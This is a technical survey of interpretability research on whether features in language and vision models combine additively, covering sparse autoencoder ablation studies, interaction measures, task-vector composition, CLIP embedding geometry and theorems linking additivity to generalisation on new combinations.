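Let h be the activation, a and b the vectors of two features, and g the rest of the network. For small vectors and a smooth g, the contrast

g(h) − g(h − a) − g(h − b) + g(h − a − b)

is approximately aᵀHb, where H is the matrix of g's second derivatives. It is zero if g is linear. Halving both vectors halves their separate effects but quarters the interaction, so strong edits look less additive than mild ones. When Ma and colleagues halved the vectors they removed from language models, the interactions' share of the variance fell in eight of nine settings.

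A nonlinear output measure can itself keep features' effects from adding. Delisle and Tan took 50 sparse autoencoder features in Pythia 1.4B and split each feature's vector into a part along the activations' dominant direction and a remainder. Removing the features one at a time raised the model's loss by a total of 2.68. Removing only the dominant parts raised it by 0.56 and removing only the remainders by 2.35, for a sum of 2.91. These effects don't sum to the effect of removing the whole vectors, even though the two parts of each vector sum exactly to the whole. Because the loss is a nonlinear function of the model's scores, some of this discrepancy may arise after the network's last layer.

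Interactions can be much larger when one part of a network compensates for another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink. GPT-2 small, an early language model, should complete it with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between words, help write this name. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The heads interacted strongly in their effect on the answer even though they all add their outputs to the same running vector.

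A part can therefore matter even if removing it alone has little effect. Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads by measuring each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads. They proved that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of its interactions, of every order, with the removed heads. When they ranked heads by how much their effect grew, a random backup ranked above a random non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

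The sum of single-removal effects is a poor guide to how additive a system is, because each removal measures an effect only when everything else is present, whereas a main effect averages over contexts. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) compared the two approaches on DNABERT-2, a language model for DNA, by weakening sets of rows in its weight matrices. On new sets, the sum of the separately measured effects had an R² of −0.02, an additive model fitted to joint interventions reached 0.52, and a model with pairwise terms reached 0.89. The interactions are strong, since the pairwise terms raised R² by 0.37 over the fitted additive model. Measured against the plain sum, the gain would have been 0.91, about two and a half times as large.

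### The SAE Additivity Residual

Ma and colleagues used fitted models of this kind to test sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in language models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token, and kept or removed each with equal probability. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features restored the original activation exactly. The response was a single number, such as the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect forms of a verb.

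They ran 384 random subsets per prompt, fitted two models to 256 of them and tested the models on the other 128. The first-order model has a constant and one term for each of the 16 features. The pairwise model adds a term for each of the 120 pairs of features. The SAE Additivity Residual, SAR₁, is the fraction of the response's variance that the best first-order model leaves unexplained, which equals one minus the additive share. SAR₂ is the fraction that the best pairwise model leaves unexplained.

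Ma and colleagues proved that if each feature stays with probability p, independently of the others, then

SARᵣ = (1/V) Σ [p(1 − p)]^|B| × (average of Δ_B)²,

where the sum runs over all sets B of more than r features. V is the variance of the response, and Δ_B is the interaction contrast of the features in B, averaged over the contexts that the other features form. The residual is therefore exactly the share of the variance due to interactions above order r. With p = ½, each pair contributes one sixteenth of its squared Banzhaf index, divided by V.

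In the earlier example of four parts that work only together, the main effects explain 27% of the variance at p = ½, so SAR₁ is 0.73. The six pairwise interactions account for another 40%, so SAR₂ is 0.33.

The language models were much more additive than this. Ma and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours each, applying the edit at one layer in each model. The median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so separate effects explained 92% to 98% of the variance. These estimates include some fitting error, and repeating the measurement with new random subsets typically changed a prompt's SAR₁ by about 14%.

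A low residual might only mean that the later layers are nearly linear over the range tested. To check this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature vectors with 16 mixtures of them, made by a random rotation that preserved the vectors' subspace and sum. The later layers were the same, so any difference in the residual had to come from the choice of vectors. The median residual was lower for the SAE features than for the mixtures in all 18 comparisons, but the size of the difference varied widely.

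| Model and behaviour | SAR₁, SAE features | SAR₁, rotated vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject-verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 |
| Gemma, naming the right person | 0.0213 | 0.0240 |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 |

The rotation also makes the edits less natural. If each feature has a strength of 1 when present and 0 when removed, the sum of the strengths equals the sum of their squares. Removing rotated vectors changes the strengths but keeps these two sums equal. If every strength lay between 0 and 1, with some strictly in between, the squares would have a smaller sum, so some feature must almost always have a negative strength or more than its original strength. These unnatural activations may cause part of the gap in the table.

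Adding pairwise terms improved the predictions in all 18 settings. The mean rank correlation between predicted and actual responses on new subsets, which Ma and colleagues call rank fidelity, rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959. Adding the same number of randomly chosen three-feature terms helped less, so the gain didn't come merely from having more coefficients. The increase in rank fidelity looks small because the first-order model already ordered most subsets correctly. Pairwise terms helped more with picking the best subset, reducing the shortfall between the model's choice and the best available one from 2.7% to 0.5% of the range of responses.

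The residual usually fell when the edit came later in the network. On a simple copying task, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24 in Mistral, but rose from 0.200 to 0.256 in Llama. The residual for rotated vectors mostly fell too, so part of the trend comes from having fewer layers left to create interactions.

Adding features to a model produced much stronger interactions than removing features already present. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering vectors for Llama, each applied at its own layer, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 exam questions. The first-order model left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39%. These vectors can push activations outside their usual range, and vectors at early layers change the activations that later vectors act on. Accuracy also changes abruptly when one answer overtakes another, so it is a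 stricter test of additivity than a difference in scores.

### Vision counterparts

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) fitted additive models to the effects of removing many components at once from image classifiers, including a vision transformer. They divided the transformer into 82,944 rows of weights and repeatedly set a random 5% of them to zero. For each image, they recorded the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes in 200,000 such runs, then fitted one coefficient per row. The additive model's predictions correlated strongly with the results of new random removals, and predicted them better than effects measured one row at a time.

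This is good evidence that many small effects in an image model can add approximately. It is weaker evidence about features such as red and cube, because a row of weights may not correspond to any feature. Each training run also removed about 4,150 rows, so the contexts were all similar. An additive fit can work well over such a narrow range even when individual pairs interact.

Two studies have removed SAE features from vision models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used DINOv2 and SigLIP, and *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a convolutional aircraft classifier. Neither compared the effect of removing several features at once with the sum of their separate effects, so the strongest evidence on whether feature effects add still comes from language models.

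### A task that depends on interactions

Arora and colleagues studied a task that a language model cannot solve by adding the separate effects of the words. For example, a prompt might describe an event that lasts from January 13 to March 13, then give May 13 as the start of an equally long period. The model has to supply "July". If A, B and C are the three months, numbered from 0 to 11, the answer is C + B − A, wrapping around at the end of the year.

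Each of the three months in a prompt could be any of the 12, which gives 1,728 combinations. Arora and colleagues wrote ten versions of each prompt with different names, events and dates. Llama-3.1 8B ranked the correct month among its top three predictions 85% of the time. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token after each of the model's 32 layers, then used functional ANOVA to split it into a main effect for each month, an interaction for each pair of months and one interaction among all three.

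The time between A and B cannot appear in a main effect. For a fixed A, averaging over B also averages over every possible gap, so no information about the gap remains. For the same reason, the answer can appear only in the three-month term. Any information the activation contains about the gap or the answer must therefore be in an interaction term. Arora and colleagues could learn only when that information appeared and whether the model used it.

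They first measured how much of the A–B term depended only on the gap. This fraction was high through most of the network, compared with about 0.09 for random vectors. The B–C and C–A terms also depended strongly on their own gaps, even though those gaps are irrelevant to the answer. Results on control prompts suggested that this pattern can arise whenever two months occur together. The three-month term had little relation to the answer until layer 17, then became organised by the answer at layer 18. The three-month term also began to account for much more of the variance, while the A–B term's share declined from a peak at layer 15.

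To see which terms mattered, Arora and colleagues subtracted them one at a time and ran the remaining layers. Subtracting the A–B term reduced accuracy most around layers 15 to 17. After layer 17, subtracting the three-month term sharply reduced accuracy. Subtracting B–C or C–A had little effect at any depth, so a clear pattern in an interaction term does not mean the model uses it.

The reverse experiment kept only the grand mean and one interaction term. The edit changed only the last token, so the model could sometimes retrieve the months again from earlier tokens. The team therefore also measured accuracy with the mean alone. Keeping the A–B term preserved accuracy until about layer 17. Before that layer, keeping the three-month term helped no more than keeping the mean alone, but afterwards it raised accuracy above that of the unedited model. Arora and colleagues suggest that the discarded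 terms had been interfering with the last few layers.

Further edits tested what the terms represent. Replacing the average A–B vector for one gap with the vector for a longer gap moved the predicted month later by the difference between the two gaps. This worked best at layers 15 to 17. From layer 18, the same kind of edit worked on the answer represented in the three-month term. A–B vectors from a similar problem about hours of the day could replace those for months and restore most of the lost accuracy. Removing the A–B term at layer 15 prevented the three-month term from forming later, which suggests that the model computes the gap first and then uses it to find the answer.

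These interactions are compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. The model may compute July and then add a "July" vector to its activation, just as it adds vectors for other features. Such a vector appears as a three-way interaction when the factors are the three input months, but it would be a main effect if the answer were a factor, like the "stimulus components in disguise" that Kobak and colleagues found in brain data. A large interaction between colour and shape in a picture could likewise come from an additional feature, such as "toy brick", that adds normally to everything else.

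### Adding task vectors and trait vectors

Researchers can also test addition by inserting vectors for two tasks at once. In *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) gave a model that takes images and text and replies in text a few examples of a task, such as identifying colour. They recorded the activation at the last text token as the task vector. Adding this vector to the activation for a new question could make the model do the task without the examples. They compared the sum of two task vectors, such as those for colour and shape, with a vector taken from examples of the combined task.

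The table gives average accuracies over the pairings that Shi and colleagues tested on CLEVR's rendered scenes and on GQA, a set of questions about photographs.

| Model | Pictures | Examples in the prompt | Combined-task vector | Sum of two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B | CLEVR | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| IDEFICS-8B | GQA | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLEVR | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
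| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | GQA | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

On GQA, the sums worked about as well as the combined-task vectors for all three models. On CLEVR, they did so for IDEFICS but failed for LLaVA and Qwen. LLaVA's combined-task vectors also failed on three of the five CLEVR pairings, but on the other two they scored 0.81 and 0.95, while the sums scored 0.22 and 0.27. Additivity in this sense therefore depends on the model and the images.

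These vectors are whole activations, so the sum counts their shared baseline twice. This inflates similarity scores and may explain some of the failures. In IDEFICS, the sum and the combined-task vector had a cosine similarity of 0.83 at the last layer tested, but sums of randomly chosen task vectors reached 0.71. Because the vectors come from text tokens, the results concern how these models represent instructions more than how they represent pictures.

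In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) combined vectors for character traits in the language model Qwen3-8B. Each vector was the average activation for responses that showed a trait, such as sarcasm, minus the average for responses that didn't. Zeng and colleagues added every pair of 19 such vectors at one layer and high strength. Another language model then scored, from 0 to 100, how strongly the replies showed each trait.

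| Outcome | Definition | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Both traits score at least 50, and neither falls by more than 20 points from its score alone | 64 |
| Dominant | One trait scores at least 50 while the other falls by more than 20 | 67 |
| Destructive | Both traits fall by more than 20 | 40 |

All 40 destructive pairs combined two traits that the model doesn't show by default. Of the 51 pairs that included at least one default trait, 29 were constructive and 22 were dominant.

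Most pairs thus failed to preserve both traits, but a fall of 20 points isn't necessarily an interaction. The somberness vector may make replies less humorous on its own, which would be a main effect of somberness on the humour score. Separating this main effect from an interaction requires the humour score under the somberness vector alone. Adding two strong vectors also disturbs the activation more than adding one. Testing random vectors of the same length would show how much of the loss comes from this general disruption, but Zeng and colleagues did not do so.

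### Product terms in a sparse autoencoder

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can represent an interaction only by giving the combination its own dictionary entry. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, added products of features to the reconstruction:

activation ≈ b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼcᵢⱼ + three-feature terms,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i. The vector cᵢⱼ contributes only when features i and j are both active. For encoder Q, entries for red and cube plus a product term with the vector (0, 0, 2) would reproduce all four activations exactly, with no separate entry for red cubes.

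A dictionary of 16,384 features has more than 100 million pairs, too many to learn a separate vector for each. PolySAE instead projects the feature strengths onto a small set of shared directions, multiplies the projections and maps the results back to the activation. In GPT-2 small, this added about 3% to the autoencoder's parameter count. In one example from Koromilas and colleagues, the product of a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature responds to Starbucks.

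Across four language models, single PolySAE features predicted labels such as topic or sentiment better than single features from ordinary SAEs, improving F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by about 8 points on average. Reconstruction error was about the same, and slightly higher in some models. If large interactions in the activations had been limiting the ordinary autoencoders, PolySAE's product terms should have reduced this error. The gain in classification suggests that the product terms instead changed how the autoencoder divides information among its features.

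Koromilas and colleagues also found that the strength of a pair's product term had almost no correlation with how often the two features occurred together (0.06), compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features. The low correlation makes it unlikely that the product terms merely reflect common pairings. The high one was bound to occur, because covariance depends directly on co-occurrence. In a steering experiment, adding the PolySAE vectors for two features made the intended compound word more likely in 71% of cases. That test used only the ordinary vectors aᵢ and aⱼ, so it doesn't show that the product terms affect the output.

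Product terms describe interactions that are already in the activation. Those that later layers create would remain even if PolySAE reconstructed the activation perfectly.

### Overlap is different from interaction

Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap, which researchers call interference. Overlapping features can still add exactly, as in the earlier grids. For example, if red has the vector (1, 0) and cube has (0.6, 0.8), a probe along the red direction gives 1 for red, 0.6 for cube and 1.6 for both.

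Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap matters only when both features are active. They define the effective interference between features i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × E[zᵢzⱼ],

the inner product of their directions times the average product of their strengths. In autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, the overall overlap between directions rose during training while effective interference fell from its peak. Directions that were rarely active together could overlap at little cost.

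The formula comes from the squared length of the reconstruction. In the example, red and cube each have a squared length of 1, but their sum (1.6, 0.8) has a squared length of 3.2. The extra 1.2, beyond the total of 2 for the separate vectors, is twice their inner product. This is an interaction in squared length, which is a nonlinear measure, but the vectors themselves still add. Costa and Tolooshams stress that we can't infer anything about downstream behaviour from effective interference alone.

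Features can also interact without overlapping. Red and cube are perpendicular in encoder P, yet an output unit with a cut-off responded only to their combination. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) found that similarity and interaction also picked out different pairs in a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can describe several layers at once. Pairs with high cosine similarity were mostly near-duplicates, while the pairs found by a measure of interaction fed into the same neuron and often had unrelated meanings. The angles between directions therefore aren't enough to find interactions in the output, and a researcher has to remove features together or examine the later layers.

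### Running the test on a vision encoder

The method of Ma and colleagues can be adapted to an encoder such as DINOv2, using the editing procedure that Li developed.

1. Choose a layer and an output. Li edited the sixth or eleventh of DINOv2's twelve blocks and measured the change in every token after the last one. For CLIP, the embedding before rescaling to length 1 is a good choice. For a classifier, a difference between class scores is better than a probability or a loss.

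2. Train two autoencoders on that layer from different random seeds. Li paired each feature with its closest counterpart in a second autoencoder and removed each in turn. In three settings, the two removals changed the output in nearly the same way for only 12% to 70% of pairs. An interaction found with one autoencoder may therefore not appear with another.

3. Choose 16 features for each picture. A visual feature can be active on many patches, so rank features by the total squared length of their contributions over all tokens, and switch each one on or off everywhere at once. Li's autoencoders for block 6 had 552 active features on an average token. The 16 strongest may not include colour or shape, so a study of red cubes should select those features deliberately.

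4. Calculate every feature's contribution once, from the unedited picture, and subtract the unwanted ones from the original activation. Running the autoencoder again after each removal could change the strengths of the other features, and the edits would no longer add. Replacing the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction introduces a further error. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* did this, and included runs with no feature removed to measure the error's effect.

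5. Run 384 random subsets per picture, fit the first-order and pairwise models to 256 and test them on the rest. For 500 pictures, this means 192,000 runs of the later layers. Reducing the number of subsets is risky. With 160 for fitting, Ma and colleagues' pairwise models improved the ranking in only 9 of 18 settings, compared with all 18 at 224. If the output is a vector, fit each of its numbers separately and divide the total squared error by the total variance.

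6. Repeat the analysis with a weighted sum of the edited layer's own activation as the output. Its residual must be zero, so any other value reveals a mistake in the code. Then try rotated vectors, half-strength removals and a higher probability of keeping each feature. An interaction that disappears under milder edits may come from unnatural activations.

7. Check the strongest pairs on new pictures, with all other features present.

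For colour and shape, the researcher should also compute the interaction contrast from real pictures of red and grey cubes and spheres, both at the edited layer and at the output. If the contrast is large at the edited layer, the interaction arose earlier in the network, so removing features at that layer cannot detect it. If the contrast is near zero at the edited layer but large at the output, the later layers created the interaction, and removing the colour and shape features should produce a similar one.

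## Evidence on the attributes of a single object

Researchers have tested addition most thoroughly on single objects, because a graphics program can render one object in every combination of colour, shape, size, position and pose. The first results for CLIP, however, came from captions. Trager and colleagues embedded six captions that combined each of two attributes with each of three objects. If the attribute and object vectors add exactly, the six embeddings are the corners of a triangular prism, and the real ones came close to that shape. When the two attributes were replaced with "a photo of a" and "a picture of a", the prism was almost flat, as expected, because swapping these phrases hardly changes a caption's meaning.

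Even an untrained text encoder produces partly additive embeddings for captions that share words. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) tracked this additive structure during training. It was present from the start when the factors matched separate words, and emerged during training when they didn't. When the probabilities the model had to learn did not split into separate factors, training destroyed the initial additive structure.

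### From captions to photographs

*Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to CLIP's image embeddings. Photographs are harder to work with than captions because a photograph of a red car also shows other things, such as a road, a driver or the sky. The embeddings for two kinds of bird on two backgrounds did not form a parallelogram when the study used one photograph per combination, but they nearly did when it averaged 30 photographs for each.

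CLIP's rescaled embeddings all have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. Berasi and colleagues therefore found the centre of the embeddings on the sphere, flattened the sphere around that point as a map flattens the globe around a city, and computed averages and sums on the flat surface. They then mapped each sum back onto the sphere and used it as a label vector for naming both the attribute and the object in new photographs, including photographs of combinations missing from the training set. The score below summarises accuracy on familiar and new combinations, and higher is better.

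| Label vectors | UT-Zappos (shoes) | MIT-States (objects in various states) |
|---|---|---|
| One caption per combination | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| Plain sums, from captions | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Sums on the sphere, from captions | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| Plain sums, from photographs | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Sums on the sphere, from photographs | 13.9 | 8.6 |

They concluded that image embeddings are not close to additive in the ordinary sense and that the curvature of the sphere matters. But the curvature seems too slight to explain a fifteenfold difference on the shoes. The average shoe photograph was 0.49 radians (28 degrees) from the centre, and at that angle flattening lengthens a vector by only about 4%. For MIT-States, the average angle was 45 degrees, at which flattening lengthens a vector by 11%.

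A likelier cause of the gap is that the label vectors differ in length. The classifier picks the label with the largest inner product, so a label vector that is 20% longer scores 20% higher at the same angle. Mapping a sum back onto the sphere gives it length 1, but a plain sum can have any length, and averages over a few noisy photographs vary a lot in length. Rescaling the plain sums to length 1 would show how much of the gap remains.

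The averages also contain more than the named attribute. The training photographs covered less than 5% of the possible combinations in MIT-States, so the average for "boat" is mostly an average of boats on water. In the supplement to *Not Only Text*, an image generator turned sums back into pictures. The picture for "boat" plus "desert" still contained water, and the one for "tiger" plus "horse" looked like a zebra. Fully crossed pictures avoid this confounding.

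### A survey of 28 encoders

Uselis and colleagues ran the largest factorial test so far to accompany their proof that features must add for classifiers to work on new combinations. They tested 28 pretrained encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, with 22 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on three fully crossed sets of pictures.

| Dataset | Properties, with the number of values | Pictures |
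|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal | Background (64), animal (68), size (3), texture (3) | 39,168 |
| dSprites, with colours added | Colour (10), shape (3), size (6), rotation (10), horizontal position (10), vertical position (10) | 180,000 |
| MPI3D, real photographs | Object colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), horizontal position (10), vertical position (10) | 64,800 |

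They used each value's main effect as its vector. Before computing the additive share, they kept only the directions that linear probes used to read the listed properties, and whitened the embeddings.

The trained encoders had an R² of about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the dataset, and an untrained encoder had 0.12 to 0.42. Unrelated vectors would have an additive share of about 0.003 on the full PUG-Animal grid and 0.0002 on dSprites. The untrained encoder was therefore already partly additive, and training made it more additive.

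After whitening, R² can be 0.5 even when interactions make up very little of the difference between two typical pictures. Suppose an embedding has ten directions that add perfectly and ten others that contain only interactions and have a tenth of the standard deviation. Its R² is 0.99 before whitening and 0.5 afterwards. Real encoders could resemble this example, because the vectors for many properties span few dimensions. In one CLIP model, the vectors for the six sizes in dSprites lay almost on a straight line, as did those for vertical position, while those for rotation followed a smooth curve in two dimensions. The vectors for animals and backgrounds spanned many more dimensions. The size of a typical interaction contrast relative to a typical colour difference would be easier to interpret than the whitened R².

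The R² also doesn't identify which properties interact. Six properties have 57 possible interactions, from pairs such as colour and shape up to all six together. Uselis and colleagues looked at the whole remainder and found it spread over many directions, with none dominant. They took this as a sign that the remainder has no structure, but many separate interactions would also spread out in this way. Background and animal alone can interact in 63 × 67 = 4,221 independent ways. Since every combination is available, the functional ANOVA could be extended to the pairwise terms with little extra work.

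### How close to perpendicular

The proof also predicts that the vectors for different properties are perpendicular. Uselis and colleagues measured this with absolute cosine similarity, which treats opposite vectors as parallel. The average similarity between vectors for different properties, such as colour and shape, was 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained encoders and 0.32 in the untrained encoder. The average within a property was 0.53 to 0.55 in the trained encoders.

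The high similarity within a property follows partly from the method. Subtracting the average makes the vectors for two sizes exactly opposite, which gives a similarity of 1 for any encoder. Three equally spaced values give 0.5.

The difference between trained and untrained encoders is more informative, but it may simply reflect the number of dimensions along which their embeddings vary. Two random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.10 in 64 dimensions and about 0.32 in six or seven. If an untrained encoder's embeddings vary mainly along a handful of directions, its colour and shape vectors will overlap more by chance, even if training does nothing specific to separate them. Comparing each encoder's measured similarity with that of random directions drawn from the same embeddings would test whether training does more than remove this chance overlap. Even perpendicular features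 can interact, so low similarity would not show that colour and shape add.

### From stable classifiers to addition

The proof that features must add concerns linear classifiers trained on a fixed encoder's embeddings, one for each property. Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

- Divisibility: every combination of values has its own region of the embedding space, where the classifiers give the right labels.
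- Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted subset of combinations label all the combinations correctly.
- Stability: the classifiers give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset they were trained on.

For k properties with two values each, a permitted subset can be one picture plus the k pictures that differ from it in a single property. The theorem also covers a second rule, under which any subset of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations is permitted. With ten properties, the first subset contains 11 of the 1,024 combinations and the second contains 513.

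The argument is easiest to follow with two colours and two shapes.

1. When a linear classifier can separate the training pictures perfectly, standard training moves it towards the maximum-margin classifier. This one puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest pictures on each side. The proof sets the scale so that those nearest pictures score +1 and −1.

2. Train the colour classifier on a grey sphere, a red sphere and a grey cube. The red sphere is the only red picture, so it must be the nearest one on its side, and it scores exactly +1. In another permitted subset, the red cube is the only red picture and scores +1. Stability makes the two classifiers identical, so one classifier gives +1 to both red objects and, by the same reasoning, −1 to both grey ones. The colour score ignores shape. Likewise, the shape score ignores colour.

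3. The classifier's weights point along the shortest line between the two classes. In the first subset, this line runs to the red sphere from some point between the grey sphere and the grey cube, a fraction λ of the way towards the cube. Call the step along this line s.

4. Now train on the grey sphere, the red sphere and the red cube. The grey sphere is the only grey picture, and the shortest line runs from it to a point a fraction γ of the way from the red sphere to the red cube. The weights are the same as before, so the step is again s.

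5. Apply the shape classifier, which gives spheres −1 and cubes +1. In the first subset, s starts at a shape score of −1 + 2λ and ends at −1, a change of −2λ. In the second, it starts at −1 and ends at −1 + 2γ, a change of 2γ. The step is the same, so −2λ = 2γ. Neither fraction can be negative, so both are zero.

The step s therefore leads exactly from the grey sphere to the red sphere. By the same argument, s also leads from the grey cube to the red cube, so the interaction contrast is zero. Because s doesn't change the shape score, the colour step is perpendicular to the shape step.

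Uselis and colleagues also proved the converse. If two-valued features add and their steps are perpendicular, standard training on a permitted subset of combinations produces classifiers that work on all of them. If the features add but their steps are not perpendicular, such classifiers can still exist, though standard training may not find them.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof depends on stability. Without it, classifiers can be right about every combination even when the features don't add. Uselis and colleagues constructed examples with perfect accuracy and an R² as low as 0.32, and showed that such cases remain possible however many values each property has. Real classifiers trained on different subsets give somewhat different probabilities, so stability holds only approximately, and the theorem does not bound how far from additive the features can be in that case.

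It also covers only two-valued properties, whereas most properties in the survey have more than two values. It assumes linear classifiers, so it doesn't constrain an encoder whose output goes to a language model or another nonlinear network, although it would apply to that network's last layer before a linear classifier. Finally, the encoder stays fixed while the classifiers are retrained on different subsets. CLIP's encoder is trained once, on one collection of pictures, and that training doesn't test whether a different collection would have given the same answers.

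### Does addition cause generalisation?

Among the 28 encoders, those with a higher R² recognised properties more accurately in new combinations. This pattern held on all three datasets and for training sets containing 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, though it flattened where accuracy was close to perfect. It also held when the probes came from CLIP-style text encoders instead of being trained. One of these tests used ImageNet-AO, a sparse set of 3,243 pictures labelled with 80 adjectives and 80 nouns. The untrained encoder's R² on this set was below 0.1, close to the 0.05 expected by chance.

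Addition would produce this correlation if it caused generalisation, but there are at least two other possible explanations. One is that both measurements depend on the same probes. Uselis and colleagues measured the probes' accuracy and computed R² only in the directions the probes used. If an encoder's properties are hard to read, its probes will be poor, which lowers accuracy directly and can lower R² by selecting directions that have little to do with the properties. R² did rise as the probes trained on more combinations, although the embeddings stayed the same.

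The other is the strength of the main effects. If one encoder has larger colour and shape effects than another but equally large interactions, it has a higher R², and its classifiers make fewer mistakes because the classes are further apart. Larger encoders trained on more pictures might simply represent every property more strongly. Many of the 28 also share an architecture or training data, so they provide fewer than 28 independent observations.

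Additive structure can also arise when training does not reward accuracy on new combinations. In another experiment, Uselis and colleagues replaced the encoder with a separate, freely adjustable vector for each combination, then trained the vectors and the classifiers together to label the combinations correctly. R² was 0.7 or more in most settings.

An intervention would be better evidence. In a fully crossed dataset, a researcher can subtract the interaction terms from every embedding, retrain the probes on some of the combinations and test them on the rest. The main effects and the encoder stay the same, so any gain in accuracy comes from removing the interactions. Halving the interactions would show whether the gain grows steadily as they shrink, and removing individual ones, such as the interaction between colour and shape, would show which of them matter. This experiment tests how additivity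 affects the probes. Testing whether it also helps during the encoder's training would require training matched encoders with and without a penalty on interactions.

### More combinations or more pictures

In 2025, Uselis and colleagues intervened on training by changing the data. They trained the convolutional network ResNet-50 to name two properties of each picture. Each property had n values, and each value appeared in k combinations during training. With n = 3 and k = 2, the network saw six of the nine possible combinations. It was almost perfectly accurate on those six, but on the other three Uselis and colleagues reported drops in accuracy of 27% to 95%, with smaller drops for some properties.

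On new combinations of properties, performance often dropped much more for one property in a picture than for the other. Digit recognition dropped by about 78% on new combinations of digit and colour. Recognition of orientation dropped by only 3% in a set of irregular shapes, and recognition of object colour dropped by 17% in a set of rendered rooms. An average over properties can hide that the network handles one of them well and has learned a shortcut for the other.

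Increasing the number of combinations raised accuracy on new combinations, made the features more additive, and brought the vectors for the two properties closer to perpendicular. Adding more pictures of the same combinations barely helped.

Accuracy also rose with the number of values when the total number of pictures was fixed. Uselis and colleagues concluded that a wider range of values helps in itself. But this experiment left out only one combination per value, so training covered 67% of the combinations with three values and 90% with ten. The improvement could come from the wider range or from the higher coverage. All these accuracies are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best stage of training using results on the new combinations.

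They then tested whether pretrained encoders were additive enough to need only two combinations per value. They estimated a vector for each value from those combinations and used the vectors to label the rest. Every encoder identified the backgrounds in PUG pictures with over 90% accuracy. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. Additivity depends on the property, and no encoder was perfect on all of them, so "CLIP is additive" is too broad a claim even for single objects.

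These experiments show that the variety of combinations affects both whether features add and how well models generalise. But more combinations also make shortcuts less useful, so the experiments don't establish that variety improves generalisation by making features add.

### Tasks that addition cannot solve

Naming a property is easy with an additive embedding, but some other tasks are impossible. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) determined which tasks a linear readout can solve on new combinations when the similarity of two embeddings depends only on how many parts the inputs share. As Uselis and colleagues summarise the result, such a readout can learn only "conjunction-wise additive" functions. Its output is a sum of contributions, one for each part and each group of parts that appeared in training.

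Suppose the readout is trained on a grey sphere, a red sphere and a grey cube, then tested on a red cube. The training data don't show any effect specific to the combination of red and cube, so the readout can only add the effect of changing grey to red and the effect of changing sphere to cube to its response to the grey sphere.

| Task | Grey sphere | Red sphere | Grey cube | Prediction for red cube | Correct answer |
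|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it red? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Price, if red adds 2 and cube adds 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Red or cube, but not both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An interaction in the embedding doesn't help with the last task, because training doesn't constrain how the readout uses it. But it can help once the pair has appeared in another context. For example, a readout might learn the "not both" rule from all four small objects and then be tested on large ones. Its training included red and cube together, so the interaction's contribution can carry over to the new size. This works only if the embedding contains an interaction between colour and shape. With exact addition, no linear readout could have learned the rule even for the small objects.

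There is therefore a trade-off between addition, which suits an encoder whose users want to name familiar properties in new combinations, and interactions, which suit tasks that depend on the combination itself. A general-purpose encoder may need some of both, so an R² below 1 is not necessarily a defect.

### Mixtures of landmarks

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Into the Rabbit Hull*) give a different account of how features combine. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 dictionary entries on DINOv2's patch tokens, with at most eight entries active per token on average. The autoencoder reconstructed over 88% of the variance, so a sum of a few vectors describes the tokens fairly well. But the entries overlapped more than the linear representation hypothesis would suggest, and the tokens of a single picture formed a connected, low-dimensional cloud even without positional information.

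Fel and colleagues propose that each token is a sum of several convex mixtures, which are weighted averages whose weights are never negative and sum to one. One mixture might place the token near "rabbit" among animal landmarks, another near "brown" among colours, and a third near "fluffy" among textures. Attention produces this structure because each head computes a weighted average of vectors from other tokens, and the model adds up the heads' outputs.

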